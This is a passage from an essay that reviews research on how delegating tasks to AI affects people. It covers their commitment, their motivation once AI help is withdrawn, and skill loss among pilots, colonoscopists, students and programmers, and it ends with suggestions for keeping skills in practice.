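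Chi and colleagues think that people did less because the goals didn't feel like theirs. Statistically, ownership accounted for most of the gap in commitment and about a third of the gap in action. But the researchers randomly assigned who wrote the goals, not how much ownership people felt. Someone who says a goal is hers also tends to say she is committed to it, so the experiment is better evidence that AI authorship lowered commitment than that it did so by reducing ownership.

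The loss of ownership was associated with a larger fall in commitment among people with less general confidence in their own abilities. The fall was 1.57 points among those one standard deviation below average in confidence and 1.01 points among those one standard deviation above. Chi and colleagues suggest that less confident people are also the most likely to ask an AI for help.

They explain the results by distinguishing "terminal" outputs from "activating" ones. An email is terminal because its writer has finished with it once she sends it. A personal goal is activating because it achieves nothing until its owner acts on it. The manager's order for spare parts is terminal, since the supplier will ship them whether or not she feels that the order is hers. Her accident report is activating, since the press gets a guard only if the report moves her to order one. If a pattern that an AI points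 out moves her less than one she finds herself, using AI for the report could leave her workers worse off, even if it makes the report better.

But the experiment didn't test a case like hers. She wanted fewer injuries before the AI wrote anything, whereas Chi's participants let the AI choose their goals. The AI had to guess what they wanted from their answers to questions that deliberately didn't mention goals, and participants agreed only mildly that the goals it chose reflected what they truly wanted. Someone given the goal of running three times a week might have spent the two weeks looking for a better job because she cared more about that.

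Commitment and importance concern the purpose, and random assignment rules out indifferent people having chosen to delegate. But the causal reading says that people who care about something come to care less, and these participants may never have cared about the AI's goals. The timing also fits the causal reading poorly, because the gap appeared at once and didn't widen. Over the two weeks, commitment fell by 0.41 points among people with their own goals and by 0.05 among people with the AI's. Chi and colleagues attribute the smaller fall to a floor effect, meaning that commitment was already too low to drop much. That explanation is hard to accept because average commitment was about 4.5 on a scale that goes down to 1.

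The experiment also had no group whose goals came from another person, and goals written by a friend might have led to equally poor results.

### Going back to unaided work

Delegating one task may also affect how people feel about the next. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues ran four studies in which more than 3,500 people did office tasks such as brainstorming and drafting emails. According to Fortune (2025), some people used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others did both without help.

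When people who had used AI moved to a different task without it, their intrinsic motivation (wanting to do a task for its own sake) fell by an average of 11 percent and their boredom rose by 20 percent, according to the researchers' own summary in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. People who had worked without AI throughout stayed about the same.

These ratings measure people's intrinsic motivation to do the next task, not how much they care about its purpose. Someone can have no intrinsic motivation to clean up after a sick child and still want the child to have clean sheets.

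Wu and colleagues suggest that AI takes over the most stimulating parts of a task, and that people notice the contrast when they return to working alone. This explanation is puzzling, because if the AI had made the first task dull, the second should have been a relief. People did regain their sense of control once they worked alone again. Perhaps the first task had been easy with AI's help, which made ordinary work feel like a chore.

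After letting an AI draft an accident report, a manager may find it more tedious to write her own notes for the monthly safety meeting. If she skimps on them, the workers may be worse off, even though she cares about their safety as much as before.

A study of about 270 professionals found, according to Penn State, that copying and pasting an AI's answers can make people doubt their skills and find their work meaningless. Finding work meaningless is closer than boredom to losing sight of its purpose. But a person may find her own part meaningless because the AI did the work, and still think the work needs doing. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that a passive role early in creative work can lower people's satisfaction, perhaps most among stronger writers. Satisfaction with one's role is also about the process.

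### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did when they lost an AI's help. In three experiments, people worked on a series of problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The table shows how they did on the last three.

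| Experiment | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 20% | 11% | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, repeated (585 people) | 10% | 7% | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 8% | 1% | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The second experiment fixed the problem by testing everyone beforehand, and the difference in skipping then shrank and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The reading experiment found a clearer difference, but that experiment was smaller and also counted any answer given within five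 seconds as a skip.

How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, the 61 percent who said they had mainly asked it for answers skipped 13 percent of the final problems, compared with 5 percent for those who had asked for hints or explanations. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may already have been less keen on fractions, although the groups hadn't differed significantly in the earlier test.

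Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation separate from ability, because there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But people are more likely to skip a problem they find hard, and those without the AI had just practised on about a dozen fractions. Some of the AI group's extra skipping may therefore reflect lost practice. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, makes a distinction that would help here, between how often people ask an AI for help and how much they keep working by themselves while help is available.

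Skipping is evidence about people's motivation to do the task itself once they have to work alone again. It can't show whether they stopped caring about the task's purpose, because solving the fractions served no larger goal. A participant who wanted to collect her $3.40 and get on with her day could do so by skipping.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Instant answers may change how long people think a problem should take, so that ordinary effort feels slow. People who never struggle with a problem may also fail to learn what they are capable of. In the checking formula, the first would raise *c*, how burdensome effort feels, and the second would lower *d*, a person's estimate of her chance of success. Neither would change *L*, the loss she wants to avoid.

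### Help from a partner

Fitzsimons and Finkel (2011) studied a similar effect of human help in *Outsourcing Self-Regulation*. They asked some people to think about how their partner helped them with health goals and others to think about help with career goals. The health group planned to spend less time and effort on their health the following week, especially if they were already mentally tired. In a second experiment, people who thought about a partner's help with their studies put off an academic task for longer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Got a Goal?* describes this as an unconscious reliance on someone else.

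Planned effort is how much work someone intends to put into a task, and it can fall for a good reason. Briskin, Kopetz and colleagues, in *For Better or for Worse?*, give the example of Jill, whose partner Jack cooks healthy meals for her. If Jill counts his cooking as progress towards her health goal, she may turn to her other goals while remaining just as committed to her health. But she might instead take his help as a sign that the goal is within reach, and try harder.

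Briskin and colleagues, including Fitzsimons, repeated the first experiment twice, with 210 and then 337 women, and got the opposite result. Women who thought about their partner's help with their health planned to put more time and effort into their health than women who thought about their partner's help with their careers (3.37 against 2.94 on a five-point scale the first time, and 3.35 against 3.08 the second).

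The women also rated, on a seven-point scale, their agreement that their health mattered to them and that "I care about my progress" on it. Hardly any other experiment on delegation includes a direct question about whether people care. Average agreement was higher among women who had thought about their partner's help with health, at 5.74 against 5.23 in the first experiment and 5.67 against 5.25 in the second. The 2011 study had found no effect on commitment, so neither study found that thinking about help makes people care less, although their findings on effort conflict.

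The replication doesn't prove that help makes people care more. The women in the comparison group had been thinking about their careers, so the others may have rated health higher because it was on their minds. Participants in both studies were also only reminded of help they already had, and didn't hand anything over.

### Effort that seems unneeded

*Social loafing* is the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. In a 1993 research review, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams found more loafing when nobody could judge a person's own contribution, when the task seemed unimportant, when a co-worker did well and when people's contributions duplicated each other. According to their *collective effort model*, people in a group work hard to the extent that they expect their effort to help produce a result they value.

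On this model, people may put in less effort because they don't value the result or because they think it will happen without them. A woman whose car has broken down may ease off once three strong neighbours are pushing it, even though she wants it to start as much as anyone. Someone who delegates a task to a capable AI is often in a similar position, still wanting the result but expecting it to happen without their effort.

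*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people put in less effort when they work with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others got each picture after a robot arm had apparently inspected the board and marked its defects. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

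If loafing means making less effort, there is little sign of it here. Both groups uncovered about 90 percent of each picture and spent about the same time on it. Both said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the boards without fully taking them in. Those students also had less practice at finding defects, because the robot had marked every one for them while the others had spent about an hour searching by eye.

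The difference in defects found is also uncertain, because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a value slightly above 0.05. Even if it is real, it is a difference in task performance. Felt responsibility, the measure closest to caring about the result, showed no significant difference.

### Ruling out other explanations

Before concluding that people who put in less effort care less, a critic has to rule out more ordinary causes. One is that work feels boring without AI after doing it with AI, which could explain the results of Wu and colleagues and some of the skipped fraction problems. This boredom should wear off, perhaps overnight, as people forget how easy the work was with AI.

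Fatigue is a poor explanation for both sets of results, because by the time the researchers compared the groups, the people without AI had done more of the work themselves and should have been more tired. Outside the lab, fatigue might explain why someone who has spent all day correcting an agent has no energy left for her own work.

People may also expect the help to return. Participants in the fraction experiments knew they would have the AI for some of the problems, and anyone who expects to have AI help next week has little reason to struggle with fractions today. The students who counted on reminders in Dupre and Ball's experiment made a similar choice while thinking about the other half of their task.

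An experiment could separate these explanations from disengagement. Researchers would first ask plant managers how much of their own budgets they would give up to prevent a hand injury. They would then randomly assign the managers to write their accident reports themselves, leave them to a human assistant or leave them to an AI for six months. After withdrawing the help, the researchers would tell half of the managers who had it that it will return next month and the other half that it is gone permanently. They would test some managers that afternoon and others after a quiet week.

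Each manager then gets two jobs. She has to write the next report by hand, which is tedious. She also learns of an injury at a press that needs a guard, which she can order with one phone call. If the cause is boredom or fatigue, reports should be worse that afternoon but not a week later. If the cause is an expectation that help will return, reports should be worse mainly among managers told to expect it. In all these cases, the managers should still order the guard promptly.

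If using AI makes managers disengage, those who had used it should be slower to make the phone call, even after a week's rest and with no prospect of help. If managers who had used a human assistant were just as slow, the cause would be delegation in general. The researchers could also ask each manager again what she would give up to prevent an injury, and compare her answer with the one she gave at the start.

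The experiment on personal goals needs a simpler addition, a group of people who choose their own goals and have the AI do only the wording. If they are as committed as people who write every word themselves, the manager can let an AI word her safety target as long as she decides what the target is.

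## Skill atrophy and the ability to judge the result

Suppose the plant manager chooses her own safety target, reads every report the AI writes, and continues to care about reducing injuries as much as she did at the start. After three years, she may still be worse at spotting a bad report because she no longer sorts the log herself. Sorting it taught her which injuries came from a worn guard and which from a rushed shift. As she comes to trust her own judgement less, she may hand over more of the work and get even less practice.

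In the checking formula, a loss of skill lowers *d*, the chance of catching a fault. When the AI got 12 percent of her orders for spare parts wrong, a check saved her $10.80 on average because she caught 90 percent of the faults. If she now catches only 40 percent, a check saves $4.80 but still takes $5 worth of her time, so she would do slightly better to stop checking. If she doesn't realise that her skill has slipped, she will keep checking, and each order will cost her an average of $12.20 in time and missed faults, compared with $12 if she sent every order unread.

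### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is about people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But an operator who only watches gets out of practice. After years of watching, an operator who could once move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments may overshoot like a beginner and make the output swing back and forth. He then won't know whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from his own clumsy correction. He also needs more skill than usual, because he takes over only when something has gone wrong.

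Watching takes skill too, since the operator has to know what the plant should be doing. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can follow its steps as it works, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable". Bainbridge calls this impossible when a company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough. That is too pessimistic for results that are easier to test than to produce. The manager can count injuries to find out whether a guard works, even if she couldn't have designed it, though by then someone may have been hurt.

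Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, so she doesn't attribute these problems to a lack of motivation. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual. She connects this with how much skill matters to people and with the value of knowing they could take over if necessary, though the operators may also have been bored.

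The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that they were relying on skills their successors would never have. Someone who has lost a skill may perform as badly as someone who never had it, but may need only some practice to recover it. Someone who never had the skill needs teaching, and may not know what good work looks like. Researchers have to study skill loss by testing experienced people before and after they get the machine, and failure to learn by comparing beginners who train with and without it.

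### Pilots who lost track of the flight

The 16 airline pilots whose minds wandered more on autopilot than in manual flight were experienced people of this kind, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours. The researchers also tested what the pilots could still do without automation. In the simulator, the pilots flew by hand, navigated with radio beacons instead of the flight computer, and dealt with faulty instruments after the researchers secretly switched off the automatic warnings. A second pilot carried out routine jobs on request but gave no advice.

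The 16 pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the computer's steering guidance turned off. When they flew entirely by hand on arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. This difference could be due to chance.

The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. Only one navigated through the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. The more serious errors came from losing track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude on the chart, said it aloud and then didn't descend to it. When an altimeter malfunctioned, all 16 said something was wrong,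 but five didn't compare it with the working altimeters, and 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude.

Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when their airspeed readings were wrong (0.76). All of them had handed navigation to a computer for much of their careers, and none practised with radio beacons any more, so delegation alone doesn't easily explain why some did better than others. The researchers' explanation is that a pilot who follows the computer's progress keeps practising the thinking, while one who lets his mind drift does not. On that view, inattentive supervision causes the atrophy more than delegation itself does.

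This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers had no earlier test scores, so they couldn't measure how much skill any pilot had lost. They also recorded the pilots' thoughts only in the simulator, not over years of flying, so tiredness that day might explain both the daydreaming and the mistakes. Tiredness should have made hand flying worse too, and the researchers found no link between mind wandering and hand-flying errors. But pilots made so few of those errors that a link would have been hard to detect.

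### Doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on it was active on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

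The 19 doctors, who averaged nearly 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Nobody randomly assigned centres to get the AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped distinguish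 haste from a loss of skill.

Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. It could also be that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors had become worse at finding them and the AI made up for only part of the decline. The researchers' interpretation is closer to the last explanation.

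Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time hadn't affected their results because such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a short period. The same reasoning makes rapid deskilling less likely. The doctors may instead have picked up a habit, such as waiting for the AI's marks. Budzyń and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's eyes moved around the image less when they had AI help.

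Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI makes doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. Becoming less responsible might amount to disengagement, but the researchers didn't measure any of these changes, and a doctor can miss an adenoma for many other reasons. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was to blame.

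Some critics accept that the doctors changed but dispute that the change was harmful. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a group of Dutch researchers describe "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on AI to spot growths may practise spotting them less and concentrate on getting the whole lining of the bowel on camera, or on deciding what to do about each growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 compared with 0.062), which is consistent with skill reallocation, but these growths are too rare for the figures to be strong evidence. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues described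 their study as hypothesis-generating.

A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found none. In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. That result is compatible with a modest fall, but not with one as large as the Polish study's main estimate, although the two studies counted different things.

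Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) casts some doubt on this explanation. A single Japanese centre put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms didn't decline. Doctors might have improved over that time anyway, though, which could have hidden some harm.

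### Learning with an AI

Beginners have less skill to lose, but they may fail to acquire it. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a chatbot set up to give hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. Practice scores were 48 percent higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127 percent higher with the hint-giving one than with books and notes alone. On an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had used only books and notes. Students who had used the hint-giving chatbot did about as well as the books-and-notes group.

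In this experiment, the output is the solved practice problems, and the purpose is for students to learn mathematics. The ordinary chatbot improved the output but harmed their learning. The tutoring version avoided this harm, but its large advantage in practice scores disappeared in the exam. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. A student who cares a great deal about the exam could therefore keep using it in good faith, because her correct practice answers suggest that she is doing well.

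Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them, then gave them a quiz. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without one. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding and fixing faults in code. Missing out on that skill is particularly bad because programmers need it to check code an AI has written.

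How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who let it write everything generally scored badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain things or asked about the underlying ideas often did well. The programmers chose how to use it, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the task, and someone who used the library every day for months might catch up.

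Some beginners seem to keep what they learn from an AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during chats. The least experienced agents gained the most. When the software broke down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Outages are rare and happen at odd times, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment. But the agents had read hundreds of good replies and seen how customers responded, which is a reasonable way to learn the job, whereas the students could copy an answer without finding out why it was right.

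The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of examinations before using AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after giving it up. The improvement from the first phase to the last nearly vanished once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors. Three of the seven did no more than 25 examinations in the last phase. That phase came on average 17 months after the first, and we might expect doctors in training to improve over that time anyway. The AI could therefore have slowed their learning without making them worse than when they started.

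### When everyone saves effort

A person who stops learning can harm others as well as herself. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, presents a mathematical model of how this might happen. In the model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how presses injure people, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as which press at this plant is causing the injuries, concerns one person's situation. In the model, context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

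Someone who works to understand her own situation also adds a little to general knowledge, but nearly all the benefit of that added knowledge goes to other people. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. She gets a working system, while a clear public explanation of the bug would mostly help others.

The AI in the model gives advice about each person's situation. In simplified form, a person works up to the point where

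*k* × *G*(*X*) × *g*(*s* + λ*e* + τ) = *e*^(α − 1)

Here *X* is the stock of general knowledge, and *G*(*X*) is the chance of getting the general part of a decision right. Her knowledge of her own situation is the sum of what she started with (*s*), what she learns through her effort *e* (λ*e*) and what she learns from the AI (τ). The function *g* is how much a little more of that knowledge would improve her chance of getting the part about her own situation right, and it falls as she knows more. The right side is the burden of the last bit of effort, and *k* is a constant. She has less reason to work if a better AI raises τ or if general knowledge declines.

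General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, for instance when factories buy new kinds of press. If everyone's effort adds *A* to it in one period, the stock in the next period is

*X*(next) = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(*X* + *A*))

where Σ² is how fast the world changes. Suppose *X* is 1 and Σ² is 0.25. The stock then stays at 1 as long as effort adds a third each period. If a good AI leads people to halve their effort, the stock falls to about 0.90 in the next period, and it would eventually settle at about 0.74 if effort stayed there. But in the model effort doesn't stay there, because people with less general knowledge gain less from learning about their own situation. They cut their effort again, and the stock falls further.

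If people cut back their effort enough in response to AI, and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "knowledge collapse". The AI may still describe each person's situation very accurately, but nobody can use the description. Each person sensibly saves effort at every step on something the AI does well. Better ways of pooling what people learn make a collapse less likely. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that deliberately making the AI's advice less precise could prevent one.

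The total collapse depends on strong assumptions. In the basic version of the model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. When they let AI produce some general knowledge, the worst case is a low level of knowledge instead of none. They cite a fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, as evidence that chatbots already reduce shared knowledge. But some of the missing questions may have been ones that people had already answered many times, and losing those would do little harm.

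People in the model want good decisions as much as they ever did, but they ignore what their learning would be worth to the people who come after them. Like the clerk who doesn't bear the loss from a wrong part, they care about only part of what is at stake. A manager who cared about workers at other plants would have a reason to investigate an injury and publish what she found, even if an AI had already told her which press to guard.

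### Which skills to keep

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it again, and people have given up many skills without regret. Van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI to calculators and autopilot. Someone who has forgotten long division can use a calculator safely as long as she knows roughly what food costs and notices that a grocery bill of $4,000 must be wrong. She can keep that knowledge without doing any division.

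The harm also depends on what happens when the machine fails. Bainbridge suggests that a plant should shut down automatically if that is simple and cheap. Its operators then don't need to stay good at rescuing it. A pilot has to keep flying while he remembers how to navigate, but a doctor whose AI breaks down can often postpone a colonoscopy. Losing some of her unaided skill is therefore less dangerous, provided she can tell that the AI has failed.

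If the AI is always on, doctors may rarely need to spot adenomas without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. But AI can't mark an adenoma that the camera doesn't show. Two Israeli doctors, Levartovsky and Kopylov, note in another letter about the Polish study that current devices don't warn doctors who miss part of the bowel or withdraw the camera too quickly. So doctors still need the skill of examining the whole bowel, even if they leave most of the spotting to AI.

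Doctors look for adenomas to prevent bowel cancer and deaths from it. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the extra adenomas that doctors find with AI are tiny, and no randomised trial has yet shown that using AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from the disease. A doctor who judges the AI only by how many growths it marks could be pleased with it while her patients gain very little. To judge it properly, she also needs to know which growths are dangerous.

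The skills people need to judge a result are often different from those they need to produce it. The manager can forget how to write a smooth paragraph about hand injuries, but she still has to notice when a report leaves something out, know that the log lists the same press under two names, and be able to tell by looking at the press whether the report is right. Five of the pilots could still fly the aircraft but didn't compare the faulty altimeter with a working one, and all five strayed from their altitude. People usually practise this checking while doing the work themselves, so when they hand the work over, they need another way to practise it.

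Bainbridge suggested that operators briefly take manual control in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off, and measuring doctors' performance separately with and without it. The manager could sort the log herself twice a year before opening the AI's report, then compare the two. At four hours each time, this would take eight of the 36 hours a year that the AI saves her. She would stay in practice and learn what she and the AI each miss. A new manager who had never sorted a log would need to do it more often at first, preferably with someone who knows the presses.
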